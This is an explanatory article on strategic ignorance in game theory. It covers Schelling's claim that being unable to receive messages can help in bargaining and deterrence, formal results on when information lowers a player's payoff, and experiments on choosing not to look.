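# Strategic ignorance in game theory: the commitment value of not knowing

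## Schelling's argument that being unable to receive messages can help

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Strategic ignorance means lacking information, by choice or by circumstance, when this changes what others do in one's favour. The economist Thomas Schelling made an early and influential case for it while writing about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a party who cannot receive messages can be safer from threats and stronger in a negotiation, provided the other side knows that messages cannot get through. The claim is counterintuitive, and it does not hold for a person deciding alone.

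### Why free information cannot hurt someone deciding alone

A prize of 100 is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes. Someone who has to guess wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 50, while someone who learns the right box beforehand collects 100. The value of information is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it, which is 50 in this case. A hint that is right three times in four would be worth 25, and one no better than a coin toss would be worth nothing. A hint can't have negative value, because the person who receives it can ignore it and guess as before.

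More generally, every choice open to an uninformed person stays open after the information arrives. Picking the best choice for each thing one might learn therefore does at least as well, on average, as picking a single choice to cover them all. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage as saying that the person is "free to ignore the observation". I. J. Good stated the reasoning formally and concisely in 1967.

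The result holds only if the information is free to get and use. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good also assumed people are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. Wheeler argues that the result can fail even for a lone decision-maker whose beliefs are a range of probabilities instead of one number. None of this affects the example of the boxes, where the prize stays in place whatever the guesser learns. Once other people are involved, what someone learns can change the situation itself.

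### Adding a second player

Suppose a sponsor pays the operator of the box game 70 per round, and she has to hand over the prize when the guesser wins. If the guesser doesn't know which box is right, she expects to pay out 50 and keep 20, so she runs the game. If she learns that he does know, she expects to pay out 100 and lose 30, so she shuts it down. The guesser's knowledge therefore reduces his expected payoff from 50 to zero when it is public, meaning that the other players know he has it. If it were secret, the operator would still run the game and his payoff would rise to 100.

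The operator and the guesser are the players, and the numbers are their payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the guesser is uninformed, it is a Nash equilibrium for the operator to run the game and the guesser to pick a box, because she would lose 20 by closing and he can do no better than guess. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The first mover acts first, and the second mover acts after seeing that action.

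The remaining term is commitment, a visible and irreversible step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options. Schelling's example, on page 24, is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose $2,000 by buying at $17,000, and at any price above $16,000 he would do better to walk away. A seller who understands this and would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept that price, so the buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself.

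### Bargaining by letter

On page 26, Schelling imagines a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins, because the other party can only accept the offer or lose the deal. He then has the parties bargain by mail. An offer binds its writer once it is signed, but the other party doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives. Both may therefore sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale.

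Suppose the buyer's letters reach the seller but hers cannot reach him, and she would accept anything above $15,000 for the house. He signs a commitment at $16,000. If she has signed one at $19,000, the sale fails, because he never saw the letter that might have changed his mind. She can get the remaining $1,000 of gain only by not committing herself. The advantage goes to the party "unavailable for the receipt of messages", as Schelling put it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where the passage first appeared. He adds that not knowing the other side's ceremonies of commitment may give the same advantage, so long as the other side is aware of that ignorance. For example, a foreigner who does not recognise "cross my heart" as binding will not give way to it.

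Schelling writes that the asymmetry "may well" favor the unreachable party, and his caution is warranted because the seller holds back only if she expects the buyer to commit himself. If she thinks he is still waiting for an offer, his silence gives her no reason to give way.

The postal example illustrates a broader claim that Schelling makes on pages 16 to 19 of the book. He counts an inability to receive messages as a form of irrationality, along with muddled values and faulty calculation, and denies that rationality in this wide sense is always an advantage. It depends partly on things a person can give up, such as a hearing aid or reliable mail. Someone facing extortion might conspicuously move somewhere remote, have a court impound his assets, or break the hand he signs cheques with. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason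 to threaten people who cannot pay, so the law is less cruel to the victims than it looks.

### Threats that do not arrive

A threat here is a commitment to do something harmful to both sides if the other side does not comply. The threatener would rather not carry it out. He commits himself because he expects the threat alone to secure compliance, which it can do only if the other side receives it. Schelling notes on page 39 that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot reach the victim's friends or relatives, and suggests, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, a law that would immediately confine them all whenever a kidnapping occurred.

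Schelling's best illustration comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, ruling in the Duke's place, holds a prisoner he means to execute but has no reason to torture. The prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother, and Angelo wants her. When she refuses him, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. In Schelling's reading (p. 140), torture became useful to Angelo only when someone appeared whom he could profitably threaten with it. The sister would have been better off if she had never made herself known. But her plea might have saved her brother, and someone who stays out of reach also gives up such chances.

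Pages 146 to 149 discuss deliberately destroying communication. A couple are arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner, and each would rather eat together at the other's choice of restaurant than alone at their own. The wife names her restaurant and hangs up. This makes her the first mover, and because her husband can't reply, he has to go there if he wants to eat with her. If she had hung up before naming the restaurant, they would both have had to guess where to meet.

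When troops face a mob, the effect of missing its threats is harder to isolate. Local police have to go on living among the rioters, who can intimidate them with hints that outsiders are more likely to miss. Schelling suggests that this helped the federal troops in Little Rock, and he says that state troops put down the Detroit riot of 1943 after the local police had failed. He offers no evidence that missing the threats was the reason, and he gives another possible explanation himself, which is that outsiders leave afterwards, so the mob has fewer chances to take revenge. His advice on how such soldiers should behave is more useful. He says they should avoid eye contact, ignore jeers and seem unable to tell one rioter from another, because a mob that believes its threats are understood will keep making them and may end up having to act on them.

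Schelling also discusses the secret ballot in the same pages, where the bully lacks information rather than the voter. She can hear his threat but cannot prove how she voted, so any punishment would bear no relation to her vote, and both of them know it. Secrecy has to be compulsory because, if voters could choose to show their ballots, a bully could order them to and punish those who refused. A person who cannot prove compliance can still hear offers, news and warnings, which someone unable to receive messages would miss along with the threats.

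### An extortion game

Suppose a victim has 100 and an extortionist can demand 30 from her. Once he has committed himself to a threat, he must carry it out if she does not pay. Carrying it out costs her 80 and him 10.

If the message arrives, she is left with 70 if she pays and 20 if she doesn't, so she pays. He can predict this, so he makes the threat. If the message cannot arrive and both of them know it, a threat can only end in the punishment and a loss of 10 for him, so he makes none. If only she knows that the message cannot arrive, he still expects to receive 30, so he commits himself to the threat, receives nothing and carries it out.

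| Situation | What happens | Victim | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | He threatens, she pays | 70 | 30 |
| It cannot arrive, and both know | He makes no threat | 100 | 0 |
| It cannot arrive, and only she knows | He threatens and carries it out | 20 | −10 |

A working line leaves the victim 30 worse off than a dead one if the threatener would know the line was dead, and 50 better off if the threatener would not know.

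In practice, the extortionist will seldom be sure whether his message will get through. Let *q* be his estimate of the chance that it does. Threatening earns him an expected 30*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 40*q* − 10, which is positive when *q* exceeds one quarter. If his estimate is correct, the victim's expected payoff under threat is 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 50*q*. She therefore keeps her 100 while *q* is below a quarter, but her expected payoff drops to about 32.5 just above it and rises to only 70 when the line is perfect. An unreliable line can thus be much worse for her than a reliable one or none. The threshold also falls if he demands more. She would pay anything under 80 to avoid losing 80, so an extortionist who asks for nearly that much can expect to profit from a threat at any *q* above about one in nine.

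It follows that the victim's ignorance must meet three conditions to protect her. First, it must be real. If she only pretends not to hear, she will still prefer 70 to 20 once the threat has reached her, and an extortionist who suspects this will send it. Second, it must be hard to reverse. A victim who can reconnect the line has every reason to do so as soon as she fears that a threat is waiting, and the extortionist can count on that. Third, the extortionist must know of it before he makes the threat. Schelling remarks on page 39 that it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat". He sets similar conditions for any commitment when he describes the house buyer's incentives as changed "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly". Ignorance need not be voluntary, however, because the extortionist cares whether his message will arrive, not whether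 the victim cut the wire or a storm brought it down.

The game also assumes that the extortionist can commit to his threat, even though after a refusal he would rather do nothing and lose nothing than punish the victim and lose 10. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) treats this as a general problem of credibility. If a threat is useful only for influencing someone, there is no general reason to carry it out once that person has acted. If the extortionist cannot commit, the victim can listen to the threat and refuse. If he can commit to punishing her only after proof that the threat was delivered, a line that is dead without his knowledge no longer ruins her. The bad result in the last row occurs only if the extortionist is committed to punishing her whether or not she has heard the threat.

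### Deterrence

Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from doing something, so a state that relies on it is worse off when its adversary cannot receive messages. Suppose a would-be aggressor, like the victim above, cannot hear threats. If the defending state knows this, it gains nothing by committing itself to retaliate, and he goes ahead. If the state does not know this and commits itself, he still goes ahead, and both suffer the retaliation.

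Schelling makes this point several times. On page 6, he writes that madmen and small children often cannot be controlled by threats. On page 11, he lists what it takes to deter a child, which includes the child's being able to hear the threat above the noise. On page 23, he writes that a threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to enforce his will on those he represents. That last case matters for states, since a government may hear the threat and still be unable to restrain its own forces.

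The adversary also needs evidence that the commitment exists, not just a statement of it, so a deterring state may want him to see more than it would otherwise show. On page 148 Schelling cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who pointed out that a country might benefit from giving foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people able to convince their own government that no surprise attack is coming. Such reassurance is part of deterrence because, as Myerson stresses, a deterrent strategy has to promise better treatment to those who hold back as well as punishment to those who do not. An adversary who misses the promise has little reason to hold back.

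Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings, in which a party truthfully reports what it would want to do anyway, such as fight if attacked. This distinction limits what a state can gain by making itself unable to receive messages. A successful warning spares both sides a fight, but a state that cannot receive blackmail threats usually cannot receive warnings either, and it may enter a war that one message would have prevented. Whether being unreachable is worthwhile depends on whether the state expects more threats or more warnings. The extortion game omits this tradeoff because it allows only threats.

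### Does the argument undermine itself?

Abbey (1991), in *Reading Between the Matrices*, argues that Schelling's book repeatedly defeats its own method. For example, she says he defines irrationality so broadly, including the inability to receive messages, that most human dealings would count as irrational, leaving very little for a theory built on rational choice to explain.

This charge is weak against the argument about messages. The victim in the extortion game has consistent preferences and makes the best choice she can with what she knows. The rows differ only in which messages arrive and who knows it, and a game can represent that directly. Calling her irrational was unhelpful, but the derivation does not depend on the word. The formal theory later treated information and timing explicitly, and Myerson credits Schelling's book with showing theorists that they needed to.

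Abbey's point about context is harder to answer. She thinks Schelling cannot both insist that outcomes depend on details an abstract analysis would discard and write as if bargaining had one logic for motorists, parents and superpowers. The extortion game shows when being unreachable helps, but not whether a given mob believes that a given soldier does not understand it. That belief depends on language, uniforms and local history. Schelling comes close to conceding this in a footnote on page 39, where he calls the subject mainly an empirical and institutional one of who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will appreciate the commitment.

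Abbey also objects to treating a state as a single actor, and this objection weakens the argument about messages more than she suggests. A person who is out of town can miss a threat, but a government has embassies, intelligence services, a legislature and a press, and a threat that misses one of them will probably reach another. Its adversary knows this and will put the chance of the threat getting through well above one in four.

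## When knowing more makes a player worse off

In the extortion game, the victim was worse off for receiving her opponent's message. Learning a plain fact can also make a player worse off. In one such game, a card is equally likely to be red or black, and two players name a colour in turn, the second after hearing the first. Each gets 1 if both are right and 0 if both are wrong. If only one is right, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0.

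### The card game

Suppose neither player has seen the card. The second player can copy the first, which gives her an even chance of getting 1, or name the opposite colour, which gives her an even chance of getting 50. She names the opposite colour, and each player's expected payoff is 25.

Now suppose the first player looks at the card and the second player knows he has looked. Naming the wrong colour would earn him nothing whatever she did, so he names the right one. She can work this out, so she copies him and each gets 1. He would have liked to promise to ignore the card and name a colour at random, but he would have no reason to keep that promise once he knew the answer.

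If he looks secretly, she still names the opposite colour. He collects 50 and she gets nothing.

| First player | First player's expected payoff | Second player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 25 | 25 |
| Looks openly | 1 | 1 |
| Looks secretly | 50 | 0 |

The information is therefore worth −24 to him when it is public and +25 when it is secret. He learns the same fact either way, so the harm comes from her knowing that he knows.

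The last row also makes it hard for him to convince her that he has not looked. If he can look unobserved, he gains by doing so whatever she does. He gets 50 instead of 25 if she names the opposite colour, and 1 instead of 0.5 if she copies him. Unless something backs up his claim that he has not looked, she should therefore assume that he has, and they end up with 1 each.

### Neyman's argument

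The figures 25 and 1 come from equilibria of two different games. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that comparing them is not a tenable way to value information. When the first player looks openly, he learns the colour, but the second player also learns that he knows it. Neyman separates these two changes by placing both situations inside one larger game and leaving the other players' information unchanged. He proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves.

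Suppose chance now decides whether the first player sees the card, with probability *p* that he does, and the second player never finds out which happened. The colour he names is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. She therefore expects (1 + *p*)/2 from copying him and 25(1 − *p*) from naming the opposite colour, so she copies only if *p* is above 49/51, or about 96%. Below that level, he gets 50 if he has seen the card and expects 25 if he has not. Above it, he gets 1 if he has seen it and expects 0.5 if he has not. Seeing the card doubles his expected payoff in both cases, because her behaviour doesn't depend on whether he has seen it. He is therefore in the same position as someone deciding alone, who can always ignore free information.

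All of this is consistent with Schelling. In the enlarged game, the first player loses when *p* rises past 96%, whether or not he has seen the card. He loses because of what the second player believes he knows, just as the extortion victim's safety depended on what the extortionist believed about her telephone line. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, read Neyman as showing that a player might prefer not to receive information because the others would know that he was receiving it.

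Neyman's objection to comparing two games goes too far if it is meant as practical advice. Someone who must either look in front of the other player or not look at all is choosing between two games, and 25 against 1 is the right comparison for that choice, though it doesn't measure the value of knowing the colour by itself.

### How common the harm is

*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) uses examples to show that information can benefit all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or none of them. In the card game, both players are worse off if the first player looks at the card openly. If the second player looks openly instead, she can always name the right colour, so her expected payoff rises from 25 to 25.5, while the first player's falls to 0.5.

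*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses a standard example from economics in which giving one player information benefits only the other. Two firms with equal costs each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing, the first mover makes 6 units, the second mover does best by making 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second mover would like to commit to making 4 units regardless. But once it has seen the other firm make 6, it would earn only 8 by making 4, so the first mover has no reason to believe it will do so.

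#### Games in which information cannot hurt

Bassan and colleagues find that zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are the only class of games in which these effects never occur. A better-informed player still has every strategy he had before, so he can guarantee himself at least as much as before, whatever his opponent knows. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most a player can guarantee himself is also what he gets in equilibrium. If a sole winner in the card game took 50 from the other player and every other result paid nothing, each player would expect zero with or without an open look. In the original game, the look makes the players worse off because it stops them from naming different colours, which is the only way to win the 50.

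The exception also requires the players to have the same beliefs. If they disagree about the odds, one player's expected gain no longer equals the other's expected loss. According to Bassan and colleagues, even a small departure from either condition can give a player reason to refuse information.

The zero-sum result also holds when the game is repeated, even though an informed player's moves can gradually reveal what he knows. Suppose two players play the same zero-sum game many times, and one knows which game it is while the other sees only the actions. Let *u*(*p*) be the informed player's equilibrium payoff in a single round if nobody knew more than the initial probabilities *p*. Aumann and Maschler showed that his long-run average payoff is the value at *p* of the smallest concave function that never falls below *u*. It is therefore at least *u*(*p*), which he could get by playing as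 if he knew nothing. Lehrer and Rosenberg extend the analysis to signals that may only partly reveal the game. They prove that one source of signals is at least as good for the informed player as another in every such game exactly when it is more informative, meaning that adding noise to its signals could reproduce those of the other.

Extra information also does no harm when the players' interests coincide. If being the only one right in the card game paid nothing, the second player would always copy the first, and an open look would raise both their payoffs from 0.5 to 1. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) prove a general version of this in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is a Pareto profile if no feasible alternative gives one player more without giving another less. If the game with better information has only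 one Pareto profile, no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more than that profile does.

The journal version, *Positive value of information in games* (2003), shows that the players can reach this profile in equilibrium and adds a partial converse. For any set of feasible payoffs (technically, a convex compact polyhedron) with more than one Pareto profile, there is some game with those feasible payoffs in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The range of possible payoffs therefore cannot rule out harm from information, though information doesn't do harm in every game with some conflict of interest. Schelling's couple are outside the safe class because they prefer different restaurants, even though both want to eat together.

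#### Two results that make the harm sound universal

Sasaki (1997), in *Ignorance as a Commitment Device*, assumes that others can observe a player acquiring information and shows that, under a broad class of conditions, even free information can make that player worse off. Sasaki concludes that excess information is "almost always hurtful" and that officials should usually limit what they disclose to a group whose interests they want to protect. Zero-sum games with common beliefs and games with a single Pareto profile are exceptions. The conclusion also doesn't apply to information that a player acquires in secret.

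Bertschinger and colleagues prove that nearly every game, including zero-sum games, allows some small change that gives a player less information and a higher payoff. They measure information with a single number, allow the noise in a signal to change in any direction, and follow one equilibrium as it shifts. Unless the player's expected payoff and amount of information rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change must raise the payoff and lower the information.

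This is compatible with the zero-sum result because the two results define "less information" differently. In the zero-sum result, a player has less information if noise has degraded the same signal. Bertschinger and colleagues measure information with a single number, which also falls when someone swaps a long weather report for a short hint about which box holds a prize, even though the hint is more useful to a person guessing between the boxes. They acknowledge an objection by Radner and Stiglitz that any such measure allows information to have negative value even for a lone decision-maker. The theorem by Bertschinger and colleagues is thus weak evidence about how often Schelling's effect occurs. Their numerical work is closer to Schelling's concern because it studies a second mover who sees the first mover's action through noise. They find that a slightly more informative signal can help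 or hurt either player, depending on the initial noise.

### Proving that one has not looked

Ignorance helps a player only if the other player believes in it, though sometimes a little belief is enough. In the card game, the second player keeps naming the opposite colour until she is about 96% sure that the first has looked. She would therefore still name the opposite colour if she knew that a safeguard stopped only one first player in 25 from looking, even though the other 24 would look and collect 50 each. She tolerates so much doubt because the prize for being the only one right is so large. If it were 3 instead of 50, she would copy him as soon as she thought he had more likely looked than not.

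Information design is the study of how someone who controls information, the designer, can influence other people's actions by choosing what to reveal. The usual models assume that players see whatever signals the designer sends. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025), each player first chooses publicly and irrevocably whether to view a private signal. If the other players couldn't observe this choice, it would not affect what they did, and a player could never lose by looking.

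Their main example is a government agency buying internet connectivity. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, but lacks the expertise to tell which. A report on its operations would let bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can invest in either solution before the auction, which allows it to bid low, or invest in neither and bid high. A large company only chooses between a high and a low bid. The table gives the small company's payoff first.

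| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one does best to invest in the right solution whatever the large one bids. The large company therefore bids low, and each gets 1. Suppose instead that the small company has not read the report, and the large one knows this. Investing blindly would earn the small company an average of 1.5 against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one. It would earn 2 and 0 by not investing, so it does not invest. The large company then bids high, and each gets 2. This outcome is worse for the agency, which wanted low bids and the right solution.

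The small company can prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out, or too soon afterwards to have read it. This is much easier than proving what its staff know. Reading the report later makes no difference if the company cannot withdraw its bid. Taneva and Wiseman say the US Forest Service's timber auctions broadly fit their model. The Service decides which parts of a tract bidders may inspect, and bidders may choose not to inspect them.

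An earlier version of the paper, which Taneva and Wiseman first circulated in 2021, collects other cases from the literature. In Palfrey's case, a firm stays ignorant of demand to make its output harder to predict. A more risk-averse competitor responds by producing less, which raises the price.

A designer can try to stop players from refusing information by making it more rewarding to look, or by giving the other players information that leads them to treat a refuser worse. Both methods change what everyone knows when they play, so the right to refuse information can leave every player worse off than if they all had to look, even when the designer is trying to maximise their payoffs.

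In some cases the designer does best if players sometimes refuse their signals. Sending them blank signals equally often would not have the same effect, because the other players don't know when someone has received a blank signal, whereas a public refusal makes that player's ignorance common knowledge.

### Cooperating without looking

In the card game and the auction, a player who stays ignorant changes how an opponent competes. He can also persuade a partner to stay by remaining ignorant. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this in 2015 with the envelope game. Each round starts with a sealed envelope that holds a small or a large temptation, chosen at random. The temptation is the amount the first player would gain by defecting on his partner. He decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. His partner sees both decisions and either leaves,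 which ends the game, or stays. If she stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

Suppose he earns 1 in each round he cooperates, and *w* is 0.75. Cooperating for as long as the game lasts is then worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 to him. The temptation is 2 in four out of five rounds and 8 in the other. His partner gains 1 when he cooperates and loses 10 when he defects, and she gets nothing after she leaves.

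If she let him open the envelope and left only after a defection, he would cooperate when he found 2 and defect when he found 8. Her expected payoff in each round would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so she would rather leave. She therefore stays only if he cooperates without opening the envelope. If he opens it even once, she expects him to do so again, so she leaves.

Given her strategy, he has no reason to open the envelope and then cooperate, because she would leave anyway. His best alternative is to defect at once and take whatever is inside, which is worth 3.2 on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8). This is less than the 4 he expects from cooperating without looking, so cooperating without looking is an equilibrium. In general, if he earns *a* per round from cooperating, the condition is that *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least the average temptation. The largest temptation matters only through its effect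 on that average, so he can be trustworthy without looking even though he would defect if he saw an 8.

With these payoffs, not looking solves the problem only if the chance of a large temptation is between one in eleven and one in three. If large temptations are rarer than that, she would accept a partner who looked. If they are more common, the average temptation is above 4 and he would defect even without opening the envelope.

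She must also be able to see whether he has opened the envelope. If he could look in secret while she went on trusting him, he would defect only on finding an 8, and his expected payoff would rise from 4 to 6. She would foresee this and leave at the first opportunity, even if he assured her that the envelope was still sealed.

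## Negotiation: choosing not to see offers or costs

Ignorance can help a player earn a partner's trust, as in the envelope game, or get better terms from an opponent. Suppose two people divide 100. The first mover claims a whole-number share, and then the second mover does the same. Each gets what they claimed if the claims add up to 100 or less; otherwise, both get nothing. A second mover who sees a claim of 90 can do no better than claim 10. The first mover can foresee this and claim 99, which leaves the second mover 1.

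### Dividing 100 without seeing the first claim

Now suppose the second mover cannot see the claim, and the first mover knows this. He still acts first, but she can't adjust to his claim, so the game is strategically the same as if they claimed simultaneously. If he claims 90, he gets it only if she claims 10 or less.

This removes his advantage without guaranteeing her half. Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium, including 90 for him and 10 for her. An even split therefore depends on convention. It stands out, so each player expects the other to choose it. If their expectations differ and he claims 60 while she claims 50, both get nothing.

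As in the card game, her choice not to look has to be public. Otherwise she does better to look and adjust her claim to his.

Poulsen and Roos tested this with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), later published as *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010). Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. In one version, the second mover decided whether to see the first mover's claim, and the first mover learned of this decision before making the claim. At first, fewer than 40% of second movers chose not to look, but by the end more than 85% made that choice. Over the whole experiment, about 82% of second movers chose to look when the first mover could not observe their decision.

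| Second mover | First mover's average claim | Second mover's average claim | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sees the claim | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Openly chooses to look | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Openly chooses not to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Secretly chooses to look | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Secretly chooses not to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

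When second movers openly chose not to look, about nine in ten players in each role claimed exactly 50. These second movers earned 15 points more than those who openly looked, while first movers earned about the same either way. Almost all of the gain came from avoiding failed deals. Second movers who saw a greedy claim often deliberately claimed too much, so that both players got nothing. In the version where second movers always saw the claim, 22% did this after a claim of 65 and 70% after a claim of 80.

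The second movers who chose not to look may have differed from the rest in other ways. But second movers with a public choice averaged about 42 points whether they looked or not, compared with 35 for those who had no choice and always saw the claim. Self-selection within the group cannot explain that difference.

When first movers did not know that second movers had not looked, they still claimed about 60. The second movers claimed about 49, and more than half the money was lost. These second movers were in the same position as an extortion victim whose phone line is dead without the extortionist knowing it.

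### Not knowing what an offer costs the other side

A negotiator can also avoid learning how an offer affects the other party. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011; journal version *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, 2013) studied this with 592 participants in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer offered either option A, which paid him €6, or option B, which paid him €4. Chance decided whether A paid the responder €1 and B paid her €5, or the other way round. She always knew which, and if she refused his offer, both got nothing.

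The interesting case is an offer of A when it pays the responder only €1. Responders said whether they would accept each option before learning which one the proposer had offered, so the table includes responders who did not receive the unfair offer.

| What the proposer knew | Responders who refused the unfair offer |
|---|---|
| The experimenters told him her payoffs | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| He had no way to learn them | 1 of 16 (6%) |
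| He openly chose to learn them | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| He openly chose not to learn them | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| He tried to learn them and succeeded | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| He either did not try or tried and failed | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| He had a choice, but she did not know what he chose | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Proposers who could not avoid being ignorant were well protected from refusal. Those who openly chose ignorance were less protected. Their refusal rate was 42%, against 60% for proposers who knew the payoffs, and the difference is not statistically significant. In another version, half of all attempts to learn the payoffs failed, so a responder who faced an ignorant proposer couldn't tell whether the proposer had tried to learn them. The refusal rate for ignorant proposers was then 32%, against 60% for those who had learned the payoffs, a difference that is only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

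The acceptance rates also show when ignorance is worth choosing. A proposer who learns that A would be unfair can offer B, which every responder accepted, and collect €4. One who offers A without looking collects €6 if the responder accepts and nothing if she refuses, so he does better only if the acceptance rate is above two thirds. The rate was 94% when proposers had no way to look and 68% when responders could not tell whether proposers had tried to look. It was only 58% when proposers openly chose not to look, which suggests that they would have earned slightly more by looking and then making a fair offer. Twelve responders are too few to be sure, but the result gives a negotiator little reason to reveal that he chose not to find out.

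### Commitment and excuses

These experiments involve different mechanisms. In the division game, the first mover lowers his claim because the second mover cannot give way to a claim she has not seen. This commitment would work even if both players cared only about money.

In the Cologne experiment, a responder who cared only about money would accept €1 from either an informed or an ignorant proposer, since the alternative is nothing. The proposer's ignorance helps him only because some responders want to punish unfairness but are reluctant to punish someone who did not know his offer was unfair. Of the 35 responders whose proposers had openly looked, 14 accepted the unfair offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had not looked. One proposer wrote that he stayed ignorant "to have an excuse". Conrads and Irlenbusch present their results as support for Schelling,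 and the results do support his conclusion that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer, but not his argument about commitment.

People may also avoid information to give themselves an excuse. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) distinguishes using ignorance as a commitment device from avoiding information because it is unpleasant or would make a selfish act harder to justify. In Cologne, 24% of proposers chose not to look when responders would see that choice, compared with 12.5% (4 of 32) when responders would not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some proposers were thinking of the responder.

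A better-informed negotiator may do worse for reasons unrelated to either mechanism. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers did worse when only they knew the buyer's preferences, and attributes this to weak strategy.

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, let two players each choose whether to learn, at no cost, which of two games they were about to play. Before playing, each player found out whether the other had chosen to learn this. They tested one pair of games with common interests, one with conflicting interests, and one that mixed the two. They found that participants understood that giving up the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their choices fitted the predictions of rational behaviour.

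A made-up example of the mixed case shows why this can work. The table gives one player's payoff, and the two games are equally likely.

| | Common-interest game | Conflict game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only this player cooperates | 3 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If neither player knows which game it is, both cooperating is an equilibrium, and each expects 5. If one of them openly looks, he will cooperate only in the common-interest game. The other player would then average zero by cooperating and 1.5 by not cooperating, so she stops cooperating. He gets 3 in one game and 1 in the other. Looking lowers his average payoff from 5 to 2, even though neither player cares about fairness or excuses.

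### Ignorance that protects the other side's incentives

The hold-up problem can arise when one party has to spend money or effort before the other decides how to divide the proceeds. Suppose a buyer can raise a machine's value to him from 50 to 100 by paying 30 to train his staff on it. The seller then names a price. If she sees that he has trained them, she charges 100 and he loses his 30. He therefore doesn't train them, she charges 50, and they miss a net gain of 20. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in two language models, which invested as buyers only when they set the price.

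If the seller can't see whether the buyer has trained his staff, he has some reason to train them. In equilibrium he does so half the time, and she charges 50 with probability 0.6 and 100 otherwise. Her ignorance therefore restores some investment, but it makes neither of them better off. She still earns 50 on average and he still earns nothing, because the sales she loses when she charges 100 to a buyer who has not trained his staff cancel out the gains from training.

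Protecting investment can even conflict with protecting the investor. In *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation*, Nguyen and Tan (2026) study a seller who receives a signal about a buyer's private cost of investing before setting a price. They find that, among outcomes where neither side can gain without the other losing, more investment always raises the seller's takings by more than the surplus it creates, so the buyer is worse off. Protecting the buyer therefore means discouraging socially efficient investment.

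The bargaining procedure matters too. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022), bargainers can build reputations for stubbornness. If the buyer can see what the seller has invested, the two agree without delay, but the seller's choice of technology is inefficient.

#### Employers who do not hear excuses

An employer may prefer not to learn why a worker failed. Suppose effort costs a capable worker 10 and raises her chance of success from 30% to 80%. Keeping her job is worth 40 to her. If the employer dismisses anyone who fails, effort raises her chance of keeping the job by 50 percentage points, which is worth 20 to her. That exceeds the cost of 10, so she works hard.

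Now suppose the employer can easily find out whether a worker who failed is capable. He would rather keep a capable worker than replace her, so he forgives the failure. A capable worker can foresee this, so she knows that effort won't affect whether she keeps her job. If the employer knew only that she had failed, he would have reason to doubt her ability and be more willing to replace her, which would make the threat of dismissal credible.

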